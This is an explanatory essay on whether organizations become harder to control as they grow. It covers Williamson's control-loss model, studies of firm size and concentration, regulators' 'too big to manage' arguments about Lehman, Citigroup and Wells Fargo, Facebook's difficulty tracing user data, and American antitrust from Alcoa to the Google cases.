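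The model depends on losses multiplying at every level, which several economists have doubted. In 1978 Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued that the effect depends on how managers supervise. If employees never know when someone will check their work, they have to work properly all the time, and a firm can add levels without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015) that a later paper refuted this mathematically. In any case, surprise checks are a remedy for laziness more than for misunderstanding, since a clerk who has misread an order may work hard at the wrong task.

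Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that monitoring could keep errors small enough for organisations to grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this too, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. But a manager who doubts a report can visit the factory and get new evidence that isn't copied from the report. She can't visit every factory, so some errors will still accumulate, though fewer than in Williamson's formula.

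Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also go further than Williamson did by claiming that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. They simulated a manager and a subordinate, both honest, who exchange slightly garbled messages. A poorly informed manager asks poor questions, and the answers leave her worse informed. In eight of the ten runs they report, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions.

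However, in an earlier version of the simulation, the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, and no collapse occurred. The collapse appeared only after the researchers made the answers deteriorate faster than the questions. Psychological experiments gave some support for this change, and the researchers accept that the model proves nothing by itself. But it describes a plausible way for a badly informed manager to become worse informed without noticing.

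### Divisions, internal prices and better machines

Large companies have found ways to pass fewer orders down the chain. In the 1920s General Motors and the chemical company DuPont organised themselves into divisions, each with its own managers and accounts. Head office decided which divisions got money and judged them mainly by their profits.

The eight-level firm in the table shows how much this could help. Suppose its chief executive treats it as eight divisions of seven levels each and gives each division head only a profit target. A target is simple enough that nothing is lost between the chief executive and the division heads. Effectiveness stays at 53 per cent, and a loss of $4.6 billion becomes a profit of about $6.6 billion, before deducting the cost of head office.

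In practice the target may be wrong. A division head can raise this year's profit by neglecting repairs, and head office will find out only when the machines break. A government department usually has no profit figure to use. The record in business is mixed. *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration*, a set of notes on the economics literature, reports that the economists Scherer and Ross found the studies of divisional firms inconclusive. General Motors, the standard example, had difficulties from at least the 1940s, possibly because its structure was rigid.

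Some firms also use prices internally. If head office sets a price for engines, the truck division can decide how many to order and the engine division how many to build, without explaining their reasons to head office. This is Hayek's argument about tin applied inside a company. The economist Kenneth Arrow weighed the advantages and drawbacks of internal prices in *Control in Large Organizations* (1964), with particular attention to uncertainty. The truck division can't tell from a price whether the engines will arrive on time, so it may hoard spares that the company as a whole doesn't need. The engine division may also be the only seller inside the firm, and then someone has to stop it from overcharging.

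Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger, because they made it cheaper to direct work at a distance. But he added in a footnote that the telephone also makes it cheaper to deal with outside suppliers. If it reduces that cost more than the cost of directing work within the firm, firms will shrink.

Firms did become flatter as computers spread. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied more than 300 large American companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s and found that more managers were reporting directly to the chief executive, while the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads had fallen by more than a quarter. Wulf later found that the average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about five in the mid-1980s to nearly ten by the mid-2000s, well beyond Graicunas's limit.

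This may mean that chief executives could manage more people, but not necessarily that they had delegated decisions. Wulf found that many had removed a layer of management to get more involved in the business below. Her figures also cover only the top of each company, so they provide little evidence of how well orders reached the shop floor.

### What studies of firms have found

The evidence mostly suggests that larger firms are better managed, which counts against the idea that size makes firms hard to manage. Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen, several colleagues and the US Census Bureau surveyed about 35,000 factories in 2010 and again in 2015. They asked whether managers tracked production, set targets, and rewarded or dismissed people according to performance, and found that larger firms scored higher on these practices.

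But the survey measured formal practices, which large firms need more than small ones. The owner of a workshop with ten employees doesn't need a monthly report to see that a machine has stopped. Well-run firms also tend to grow, so good management may explain their size, rather than the reverse. The survey does give some support to control loss. About 40 per cent of the variation in scores was between factories belonging to the same firm, so head offices had evidently not got all their factories to work in the same way.

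An experiment in India provides better evidence that management affects firm size. Bloom and other colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile factories and compared them with similar factories that got much less help. Productivity rose 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the full help were opening more factories. The experiment involved only 17 firms, but the result is what Williamson's model predicts if better management raises α.

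Staffan Canback looked for control loss more directly in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002), a doctoral thesis on the 784 largest American manufacturers in 1998. He concluded that bureaucratic problems such as distorted communication grew with size and reduced growth and profits, while economies of scale had the opposite effect. A divisional structure reduced the damage. The thesis is one of the few attempts to test the theory as a whole. But it compared large firms with even larger ones at a single point in time, so it could not show how a company changed as it grew, and it provides little evidence about small firms.

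The two effects may roughly cancel out for many firms. Canback, Samouel and Price (2006), in *Diseconomies of Scale*, quote George Stigler's remark that if size were a great advantage, smaller companies would "soon lose the unequal race and disappear". In fact, small and giant firms have both survived. Scherer and Ross also found that efficiency was similar over a wide range of sizes. This counts against Brandeis's belief that fair competition would shrink large firms. It also weakens the argument that a particular giant is necessary for low costs, since Scherer and Ross thought American manufacturing was considerably more concentrated than economies of scale required.

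### A century of rising concentration

The longest record of company size comes from tax returns. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used Internal Revenue Service tables, published since 1918, that group American corporations by size. From these they estimated the largest firms' share of all corporate assets, sales and profits.

The largest 1 per cent of corporations held 70 per cent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent by 2018. The share of the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. Most of the increase came before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and afterwards in services, retail and wholesale trade.

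These figures are hard to reconcile with a strict limit on size that firms had already reached in Brandeis's time. The economy grew enormously over the century, so a firm had to grow a great deal just to keep the same share. One possible reason for the trend is investment in research and information technology. In an earlier version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in these areas, and that these industries also increased their output faster. Those investments may have raised α, or they may have lowered large firms' costs by enough to outweigh their control loss.

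The tax data do not show that control loss is unimportant. The largest 0.1 per cent includes thousands of companies, most of them far smaller than General Motors, and Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the few largest companies tend to find weaker trends. The tax data also measure assets and sales, whereas Williamson's model is about people. An oil company can double its assets by building larger refineries without adding a level of management.

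Canback's *Limits of Firm Size* argues that the real limit is on the number of employees, and that this limit stayed fairly stable while companies' assets and output grew. No American company had more than a million employees when he did his research. Walmart has since passed that number and now employs about 2 million people. But it runs thousands of similar shops, and Coase expected a firm that repeats the same kind of work to be easier to organise.

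Kwon and colleagues say that their figures do not measure market power either. A national chain may end local monopolies in a hundred towns, giving shoppers more choice, while making the country's retail trade more concentrated.

### Control by the top and control from outside

All these models measure how well an organisation carries out the wishes of the person at the top. In Williamson's model the ideal firm has an α of 1, whatever the chief executive wants. Suppose a railway president tells his agents to refuse every claim for damaged freight, and some of them quietly pay the honest ones. Those payments count as control loss in the model. If all the agents obeyed, the railway would be easier to run, but customers with honest claims would go unpaid.

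The political scientist James Q. Wilson wrote in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975) that people who complain about bureaucracy may mean an apparatus so large that it has become immune from popular control, or an agency of any size that private interests have captured. The models of control loss describe neither problem directly, because a minister can have complete control of his department while ignoring the voters, and a captured agency can follow its leader's orders perfectly.

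Control loss may still make an organisation harder for outsiders to oversee. Downs pointed out that the head of a large bureau knows that much of what happens in it cannot be justified by its official goals, and so fears a thorough investigation and tries hard to avoid attracting one. If Downs is right, the leaders with the least control over their organisations also have the strongest reason to hide this from the people meant to oversee them.

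## Banks too big to manage, from Lehman Brothers to Citigroup

A bank is too big to manage if its own executives can't keep it under control, and too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels it has to rescue it. The two often go together, but a giant bank that owned nothing except government bonds might be simple to run and still too important to lose. A badly managed small bank can also do great harm. According to Patomak's *OCC Acting Comptroller Discusses “Too Big to Manage” Banks, Four-Step Escalation Framework*, Penn Square, a small bank that failed in July 1982, helped bring down Continental Illinois, the bank whose case gave rise to the phrase "too big to fail".

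After the financial crisis of 2008, governments worried mainly about banks that were too big to fail. In 2023 Michael Hsu, a senior American bank regulator, argued that some banks might also be too big to manage. His argument closely resembled Brandeis's about the New Haven Railroad, and it can be partly tested against the later history of Citigroup and Wells Fargo.

### Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, count 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. IFR's *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big* gives more than 7,000 legal entities in 40 countries, presumably including companies that Lehman set up for single deals. The collapse led to at least 75 separate bankruptcy proceedings.

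Creditors claimed about $1.2 trillion from Lehman. The bank was also a party to more than 900,000 derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. A company that had used one to protect itself against rising interest rates could usually end the contract as soon as Lehman went bankrupt. The two sides then had to agree on what the contract had been worth. Small customers ended their contracts within weeks, but large institutions took several years, and the final settlements took longer.

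Liquidating Lehman's American brokerage took 14 years, until September 2022, though every customer with a valid claim recovered the full amount, according to ElevenFlo's *Lehman Brothers Inc*. The parent company's bankruptcy was still open in early 2026, more than 17 years after it began. By then, the Lehman estates had paid out more than $129.5 billion, ElevenFlo reports.

Lehman's executives badly misjudged how close the bank was to failing. In August 2008 they decided against hiring bankruptcy lawyers, because they still hoped for a buyer and feared that preparing for bankruptcy would help cause it. They hired Weil, Gotshal & Manges on 10 September, five days before the filing. The firm later wrote in *Resolution Authority* that Lehman's leaders had little doubt a solution was coming. The rushed filing may have cost creditors as much as $75 billion, but Fleming and Sarkar also report the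 view that the estate lost little on its derivatives because courts later threw out some inflated claims against it.

The officials who tried to arrange a rescue had not supervised Lehman. Baxter (2010), the New York Federal Reserve's general counsel, testified that his bank had no role in supervising the firm, and that the SEC oversaw its brokerage. The New York Fed had watched Lehman's finances worsen and pressed its executives to find a lasting solution, but could not force them to.

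All this is good evidence that Lehman was too complicated to wind up quickly, but weaker evidence that it was too complicated to run. A bank with only five subsidiaries can also put off preparing for bankruptcy in the hope of finding a buyer. Lehman also depended heavily on short-term loans, as the New Haven had. Its American brokerage was borrowing $80 billion in one short-term market at the end of May, but only $650 million by 19 September, four days after the parent company's bankruptcy.

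### Living wills

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to write living wills, plans for winding themselves up quickly under ordinary bankruptcy law. In *Determinations and Feedback on Resolution Plans* (2016), Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), said the plans were meant to show that each bank could fail in an orderly way at no cost to taxpayers. A bank with hundreds of subsidiaries has to work out which of them would go bankrupt, where the others would get cash and who would keep the shared computers running.

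In April 2016, nearly eight years after Lehman Brothers failed, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve jointly rejected five of the eight plans they had reviewed for how the country's biggest banks would go through bankruptcy. The rejected plans came from Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The regulators found that each was "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). They had never made such a joint finding before, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Judgment on 2015 Domestic First Wave Resolution Plans* (2016).

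Mondaq (2016) reported that neither agency rejected Citigroup's plan for closing down, although they told it to fix some shortcomings. Four years later regulators found the bank's everyday controls inadequate, so a bank can evidently have an acceptable closure plan and still be poorly controlled.

The plans may still make a bank easier to split up. The largest banks must identify businesses they could sell quickly and prepare them for sale. This would give parts of a bank some of the independence that made it practical to break up the electricity holding companies after 1935.

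### Hsu's argument from limited attention

*Detecting, Preventing, and Addressing Too Big To Manage* (Hsu, 2023) argues that a bank can become so big and complex that its controls fail too often, even if its managers are good, because "effective management is not infinitely scalable". Hsu gave it as a speech at the Brookings Institution while he was acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The combined assets of the five largest US banks had grown from about $3 trillion to more than $12 trillion in twenty years.

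Like Brandeis, he started from the fact that the people at the top have limited time. They deal only with problems that somebody has judged important enough to bring to them, and large banks often judge importance by percentages. Suppose a bank with 2 million customers overcharges 20,000 of them, or 1 per cent, and then merges with a bank of the same size that has not made this mistake. The same 20,000 people have still lost money, but they are now only 0.5 per cent of customers, so the problem may no longer reach the chief executive.

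Hsu advised banks to look at the number of people affected as well as the percentage. This is sensible, but it takes up more of the chief executive's attention, which he says is fixed. If both banks in his example had been bringing their chief executives every problem that affected 20,000 customers, the merged bank would bring one chief executive twice as many. At some point she would have to ignore some or delegate them. Hsu's example therefore supports limiting the size of banks more than it supports changing how they write reports.

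Hsu gave four other warning signs. One is that managers blame each failure on a single bad employee. He had found that most nasty surprises had several causes, though blaming one person often seems reasonable because a bank with 200,000 staff is bound to have some dishonest ones. He wanted other departments to prove that they did not have the same weakness.

Hsu also worried when government examiners kept finding more problems than the bank's own staff. Banks rely on three groups to catch mistakes: the employees who do the business, separate risk managers, and internal auditors. If all three regularly miss problems that examiners notice, the bank is relying on its regulator as a fourth. Hsu suggested tracking the ratio between the problems examiners found and those the bank found itself.

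Another sign was indifference among senior executives. Hsu had seen them roll their eyes at examiners' findings, as if outsiders could not know the bank better than they did. The last sign was a rushed merger. If two banks connect their computer systems without properly replacing either, employees may have to copy information by hand from one to the other, and the extra work can outweigh the savings that justified the merger.

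Hsu said there was growing evidence for his view, but he relied almost entirely on his own experience. His ratio could be used to test that view by checking whether examiners find a larger share of the problems at bigger banks. Outsiders can't easily do this, since most of the findings are confidential. Some of the other signs, such as bankers rolling their eyes, could appear at a bank of any size.

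### From a private finding to a forced sale

Hsu thought that new executives, larger budgets, better plans and more risk managers would achieve little at a bank that really was too big to manage. He thought the most effective solution was to simplify the bank by selling or closing parts of its business. But he needed a way to distinguish such a bank from one that was merely badly run, and he proposed four steps.

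Examiners would first tell the bank privately what was wrong, in a notice called a "matter requiring attention". If the bank did not fix a serious problem, the OCC could issue a public order and perhaps a fine. If the problem persisted, the OCC could restrict the bank's growth or activities and, if that failed too, force it to sell businesses. Hsu argued that repeated failure to fix known problems would be presumptive evidence that the bank had reached the limits of what anyone could manage.

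Giving a bank several chances before it loses anything is fair, but it is a poor way to find out whether size is the problem. Managers who could fix the bank but don't want to spend the money would fail in the same way as managers who tried hard and couldn't. Hsu acknowledged that missed deadlines could reflect either inability or unwillingness, so a bank that reached the last step might just need different managers.

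In May 2023 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency added a policy to its enforcement manual under which it could require a bank with persistent weaknesses to shrink, sell subsidiaries or leave some markets (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

Critics thought the final step was impractical. Carleton Goss, a lawyer who works on OCC cases, called it "a drastic remedy" in an interview with S&P Global (2023). He pointed out that only another fairly big company could buy a large part of a giant bank, so the sale might create a new bank with the same problem. This objection is serious when a whole division is sold to a competitor, but weaker when shareholders are given separate shares in it, as happened with Standard Oil.

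Patomak, which advises banks, objected that the OCC had traditionally not treated size alone as a sign of risk. A large bank with simple loans might be safer than a small one that lent recklessly. This suggests that total assets are a bad measure of how hard a bank is to manage, but it doesn't refute Hsu, who had talked about complexity as well as size. Patomak also noted that on the day of the speech the OCC approved a merger that created the country's 13th-largest commercial bank. The OCC's decision letter did not discuss in detail whether the new bank would be manageable.

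### Citigroup after six years of orders

In October 2020 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) ordered Citigroup, the third-largest American bank, to fix its risk management and data. The OCC also fined it $400 million. *This could be good news for Citi people* (Butcher) quotes the OCC's finding that the bank had no controls "commensurate with the bank's size, complexity, and risk profile". Citigroup could in principle meet that standard by improving its controls or by becoming smaller and simpler.

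Earlier that year Citigroup had mistakenly sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Portfolio's *Hat év vesszőfutásának vethet véget a Citigroup* (2026), a Hungarian news report, traces the orders to this payment. But Reuters' *Citi underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion after incorrectly recording trades* describes the problems behind them as longstanding, so the payment probably at most prompted the orders. The mistake itself is little evidence of whether Citigroup was too big, because any bank can send money by accident, although only a very large one can send that much.

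Repairs have been slow and expensive. In 2024 regulators fined Citigroup another $136 million for delays in fixing its data, and the OCC added requirements to its order. It removed them in December 2025, but the original order remains. Bautzer and Anand report in *Citi souhaite résoudre rapidement ses contraintes réglementaires aux États-Unis* that Citigroup spent $3.3 billion on the work in 2025, and that its chief executive, Jane Fraser, has said about 90 per cent is complete.

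Last summer the bank's own auditors rejected some of its evidence that it could trace totals back to their sources. If a report shows $40 billion of loans to airlines, for example, the bank should be able to find the individual loans behind that total. The Defense Department has had similar trouble matching its accounts to its engines and spare parts.

In November 2026 Reuters reported that a European trading unit of Citigroup had understated its risk-weighted assets by about $35 billion. Regulators use this figure, which gives more weight to riskier assets, to decide how much capital a bank needs. The unit had used an internal model that regulators had not approved for the trades in question. The error was only about 2.7 per cent of the group's total risk-weighted assets, but Citigroup had to put more capital into the unit because of it. Hsu thought a percentage could hide this kind of problem.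 But Citigroup said that it had found and corrected the error itself and that the unit had always met the legal minimum, which Hsu would have counted in the bank's favour.

Citigroup has also been simplifying itself without a regulator's order. By June 2026 it had sold ten foreign retail banking businesses in five years, most recently in Poland (Kline, 2026, *Citi's overseas retreat advances with sale of Polish business*). The Polish sale didn't end the bank's problems with regulators, which suggests that simplification isn't a quick solution either. But most of those problems concerned data and risk across the whole bank, and leaving Polish retail banking would do little to fix them at a trading desk in London. In July the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, warned Citigroup against a large acquisition, in a letter described in Law360's *Citi Should Be Shrinking, Not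 Shopping, Sen. Warren Says*.

Citigroup's repairs are still unfinished after six years. Hsu would expect this from a bank that is too big to manage, but it would also be unsurprising at a bank that had neglected its computers for decades and was now replacing them. The second explanation will look more plausible if Citigroup satisfies its regulators in 2027.

### Wells Fargo and the growth cap

Regulators went further with Wells Fargo than with Citigroup. In 2018, after a scandal over fake customer accounts, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its management. The Fed had never imposed such a cap on a bank before, according to Reuters (2026). Wells Fargo also had to replace four directors that year.

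The cap gave Wells Fargo's executives a strong reason to fix the problems, because the bank could not grow along with its competitors until they did. It also stopped them from spending their time on large acquisitions. But a cap of this kind does not make a bank simpler, and Wells Fargo could have moved into riskier or more complicated business while staying the same size.

The Fed lifted its cap on Wells Fargo's growth in June 2025, after outside reviewers and its own staff had examined the bank's improvements. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had been in charge of supervision, credited "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision" in a statement quoted in RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The Fed ended the rest of the 2018 order in March 2026, saying that the repairs had taken nearly a decade. Wells Fargo (2026) reported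 assets of about $2.1 trillion that month.

Wells Fargo's case counts against Hsu's claim that the usual remedies do little for a giant bank. The bank changed its leaders, improved its plans and strengthened its controls, and regulators eventually accepted the result. It sold some businesses during those years, including its asset manager, which made it somewhat simpler. But nobody broke it up, and it is now larger than the cap allowed.

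Hsu could answer that Wells Fargo was badly managed but never too big to manage. That may be true, but if he says the same of every bank that recovers, no recovery can count as evidence against his theory. The case supports his four steps more than his theory, since the third step, restricting growth, seems to have worked.

Not everyone agreed that the bank was fixed. In a letter to the Fed in June 2025, House Financial Services Committee Democrats and a Senate colleague listed further penalties Wells Fargo had received under the cap, including a $35 million SEC fine for failing to act in its investment clients' best interest. Regulators had also needed seven years to reach a decision they were comfortable with, during which customers kept using a bank with known weaknesses.

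### Whether large banks cost less to run

Large banks usually justify mergers by pointing to economies of scale. Like Insull's power stations, a payments system costs less per customer when more people use it. Early studies of American banks mostly found such savings only up to a modest size. In 2013, however, the economists Joseph Hughes and Loretta Mester found substantial savings even at the largest banks, once they accounted for the different risks that large banks chose to take.

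Large banks' low costs may partly reflect the expectation of a government rescue. Suppose a bank borrows $1 trillion, and lenders accept an interest rate 0.3 percentage points lower because they expect the government to save it. The bank saves $3 billion a year, which can make it look better run than it is. Richard Davies and Belinda Tracey found in 2014 that the apparent savings at the largest banks disappeared when they corrected for this advantage. Hughes and Mester thought that their result did not depend on it, so the question remains open.

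A bank could save money through its size and still be unmanageable. A forced break-up would then cost customers and shareholders those savings. Hsu himself said the country needed large banks and that its economy depended on their success.

### The rules since August 2026

On 27 August 2026 the OCC deleted the policy on persistent weaknesses that it had added to its manual in 2023. It and the FDIC also adopted a rule that narrows when examiners can tell a bank to fix something. Examiners must now usually show that a practice is imprudent and could materially harm the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund, or that it has already harmed the bank. They can also act if the bank has broken a banking law. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but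 uses comparable standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

In a statement by the OCC (2026), the new Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, said that examiners and banks should put serious financial risks and violations of law ahead of paperwork and procedures. Hsu's point about limited attention gives Gould some support. If a chief executive has time for ten problems, a list of forty findings about documentation may distract her from loan losses that could ruin the bank.

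But the new standard brings back the problem with percentages. Overcharging 20,000 customers by $100 each takes $2 million from them, which could matter to a small bank's finances but would hardly be noticeable at a bank with $2 trillion in assets. Examiners could still act if the overcharging was illegal. If it came from a weakness that had not yet led to a violation of the law, they might only be able to make what the OCC now calls a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore.

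The OCC still treats large banks differently. Its new manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), directs officials to intervene as little as they reasonably can, but allows them to act sooner against a large or complex bank than against a small one. The OCC will end an order once a bank has met the order's essential requirements, even if minor ones remain. That could help Citigroup with the last tenth of its work, though the Fed's board must vote separately on the Fed's own order. The OCC can still take any enforcement action the law supports, but the manual no longer includes the warning to banks that repeated failure could end in a forced sale.

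## Facebook, Google and the return of antitrust aimed at size

Citigroup's auditors could not always trace a total back to the loans behind it. Facebook's engineers have described a similar problem with personal data. Unlike a bank, Facebook has no permanent examiners. Since 2020 the American government has pursued antitrust suits against Facebook's owner, Meta, and against Google. For some of that time, admirers of Brandeis ran the agencies responsible for the suits. Meta won its case and Google lost two, but no judge has broken up either company.

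### Where Facebook keeps its users' data

Facebook users sued the company after learning in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of people without their consent. The court ordered Facebook to hand over what it had collected about the plaintiffs. Facebook mostly supplied what any user can download with a public tool, and argued that the rest was outside the case. In 2020 the judge ordered the company to include data it had gathered elsewhere on the internet and the predictions it had made from that data.

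Two years later the two sides were still arguing about where those data were. At a hearing in March 2022, a court-appointed expert, Daniel Garrie, asked two Facebook engineers what personal data some 55 of the company's systems might hold (The Intercept, 2022). Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, replied that he did not think any one person could answer that, and that even a team would need significant effort. Garrie thought somebody must have a diagram. Zarashaw answered that Facebook's engineers rarely made one and that the code was often its own design document. He said this had terrified him when he joined.

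Privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team had made much the same complaint in a 2021 document that Vice obtained. They wrote that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it could not confidently promise regulators that it would not use certain data for certain purposes. They compared controlling the data to trying to get ink back into its bottle after pouring it into a lake.

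The data are hard to trace because so many systems copy and combine them. Suppose a woman gives Facebook her phone number so that it can text her a login code. A second system copies the number to find people she may know. A third uses those people, her location and the pages she likes to calculate that she will probably move house soon. The advertising system stores only that prediction. If she then asks Facebook to stop using her number for advertising, Facebook can delete the number, but the prediction will remain, and nothing in it shows where it came from. To trace it back to her number, an engineer would have to read the code of all the systems in between. The example is invented, but Facebook did use security phone numbers for friend suggestions and advertising until researchers and journalists caught it.

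Since 2018, European law has required companies to specify the purpose for which they collect personal data and not to reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Facebook denied that the document showed it was breaking such laws, and said the engineers had left out its extensive controls. One of these is a marker that stays attached to data when a user has opted out of their use in advertising. But company representatives told Vice that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data, and that it was building tools to trace more data automatically. After the hearing, a spokeswoman said it was no surprise that a single engineer did not know where everything was.

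Her reply is reasonable, since no single person at a carmaker could explain every part of an engine either, but a carmaker has drawings and Facebook often had no equivalent. Zarashaw's testimony also suited the company, because a court may demand less if a search looks impossibly hard. The internal document is better evidence because it was written for colleagues, though it was also meant to persuade the company to spend money on the problem, which gave its writers some reason to make the problem sound bad.

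Size probably matters less here than how Facebook built its systems. A start-up that let every program copy every file would also soon lose track of its data, while a giant could label each item with its permitted uses from the start. Facebook's 3 billion users add little to the confusion, because the same code handles all of them. The confusion gets much worse, and the repair more expensive, when many teams build systems that draw on each other's data.

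### Antitrust after 1945

American antitrust law came closest to Brandeis's view in the 25 years after the Second World War. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand ruled that Alcoa, which made more than 90 per cent of the country's new aluminium, was an illegal monopoly. Alcoa had kept adding capacity before anyone else could enter the business, rather than using Standard Oil's methods. Hand worried about the individual's helplessness, but he wrote that size does not determine guilt, and he judged Alcoa by its share of the market. The courts never broke Alcoa up. It gained competitors mainly because the government sold the aluminium plants it had built during the war to two other companies.

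Congress went further in 1950 with the Celler–Kefauver Act, which extended the Clayton Act to purchases of a competitor's factories. Its supporters feared that a few giant companies would take decisions away from local communities and eventually provoke the government into taking control of industry. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two shoe companies and said Congress had accepted "occasional higher costs and prices" to keep industries fragmented. Four years later, the Court stopped two Los Angeles grocery chains from merging, although together they had only 7.5 per cent of the city's grocery sales.

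Some economists who later defended large firms had once shared the fear of them. Orbach and Campbell Rebling quote a 1952 essay in which George Stigler called for breaking up big businesses, partly because they gave people an excuse for big unions and big government. In his memoirs, Stigler marvelled at how confident he had been. Orbach and Campbell Rebling also point out that no court has ever held size alone to be illegal. In their account, economists turned the fear of absolute size into a fear of relative size, which courts measure by market share.

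The legal scholar Robert Bork argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that the merger rulings protected inefficient firms at their customers' expense. He and others associated with the University of Chicago wanted judges to apply the consumer welfare standard, which asks how a firm's conduct affects buyers, mainly through price, output and quality. If two grocery chains merged, cut their prices by 3 per cent and drove ten small grocers out of business, Bork would have allowed the merger, while a judge in the 1960s might have blocked it to save them.

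Bork's standard gave judges a question that evidence could help to answer. Under the older law, they had to weigh cheaper groceries against the independence of grocers, with no rule for trading one off against the other. But Bork also claimed that Congress had intended his standard, which is hard to reconcile with Senator Sherman's speech about kings and autocrats of trade. By the early 2000s the courts and the Justice Department had largely accepted the standard anyway, and the government brought fewer monopoly cases.

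### The neo-Brandeisians and their critics

In 2017 Lina Khan, then a law student, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that Bork's standard could not deal with Amazon. Judges doubted that firms would sell below cost, since they would have to recover the losses later by raising prices. Khan replied that Amazon's investors rewarded growth over profit, so it could sell below cost for years. She also objected to Amazon playing several roles at once. A toymaker may depend on Amazon to reach customers while Amazon tracks which toys sell best and brings out its own versions. Shoppers may pay no more for toys, so a test based on prices would not detect the toymaker's dependence.

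Khan belonged to the neo-Brandeisians, a group of scholars and campaigners who wanted antitrust law to oppose concentrated private power as such. In 2021 President Joe Biden made her chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), put Jonathan Kanter in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division and brought Tim Wu, whose 2018 book took its title from Brandeis, into the White House. They rewrote the guidelines for reviewing mergers and blocked several mergers. But Congress did not change the Sherman Act, so they still had to prove market power in court.

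Robert Atkinson and Michael Lind defended large firms in *Big Is Beautiful* (2018). They argued that big companies are on average more productive than small ones, pay better and do more research, so a policy that favours small firms makes the country poorer. *Brandeis Was Not a Populist*, from Atkinson's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that when Brandeis spoke of freedom, he meant the freedom of small-town merchants and bankers from competitors who would undersell them. It adds that the regions that most strongly supported laws against chain stores were also among the most hostile to laws protecting black Americans and organised labour.

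The article is right that shopkeepers gained from such laws while their customers paid for them. But it is unfair to Brandeis when it claims he believed that firms could become big only by cheating. He admired both Carnegie and the English Cooperative Wholesale Society. Probably few small-town merchants welcomed his hope that workers would one day run businesses. A law against chain stores may be good or bad regardless of what else its supporters believed.

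Noah Smith, an economics writer, is a more sympathetic critic. He supported stronger antitrust enforcement for years because studies suggested that rising concentration was increasing profits and holding down investment and wages. In Noahpinion's *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, he writes that he is more worried about corporate power than he was a decade ago, partly because of AI, but has lost confidence in the movement. He complains that Barry Lynn, one of its founders, blames monopoly for almost everything, including racism. Smith cites several studies that found employers had become less concentrated in local job markets in recent decades. If they are right, local concentration cannot explain problems that got worse over the same period. He also cites research showing that companies' markups, the gap between their prices and their costs, stayed constant during the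 post-pandemic inflation, which some politicians blamed on corporate greed.

These findings weaken the movement's economic claims more than they weaken Brandeis's political argument. A town may have more employers to choose from than it did in 1990, while the companies that own them have more influence in Washington. But Smith's complaint still applies, because the movement's leaders used those economic claims to win support.

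### Google: two monopolies and no break-up

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search, in part by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its web browser, Chrome. In September 2025 he refused, and instead ordered Google to supply competitors with data and search results. More than a year later they were still waiting for much of it, and *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reported that Mehta was losing patience. Mehta had let the payments to Apple continue. Google has appealed, and the government wants the appeals court to stop those payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

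The second case concerned the auctions that decide which advertisements people see on websites. When someone opens a news page, a program called an ad server offers the empty space for sale on the publisher's behalf. An exchange collects bids from advertisers, and the winning advertisement appears as the page loads. Google owns the leading ad server, the leading exchange and a popular tool that advertisers use to bid, so it acts for the seller and the buyer and also runs the auction. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied its ad server to its exchange.

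Google's ad exchange keeps 20 per cent of each sale, so a publisher gets $8 of every $10 an advertiser pays. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, the government's expert estimated that ending just one of Google's rules, which stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices on different exchanges, would cut the fee to about 16.6 per cent, leaving the publisher with about $8.34.

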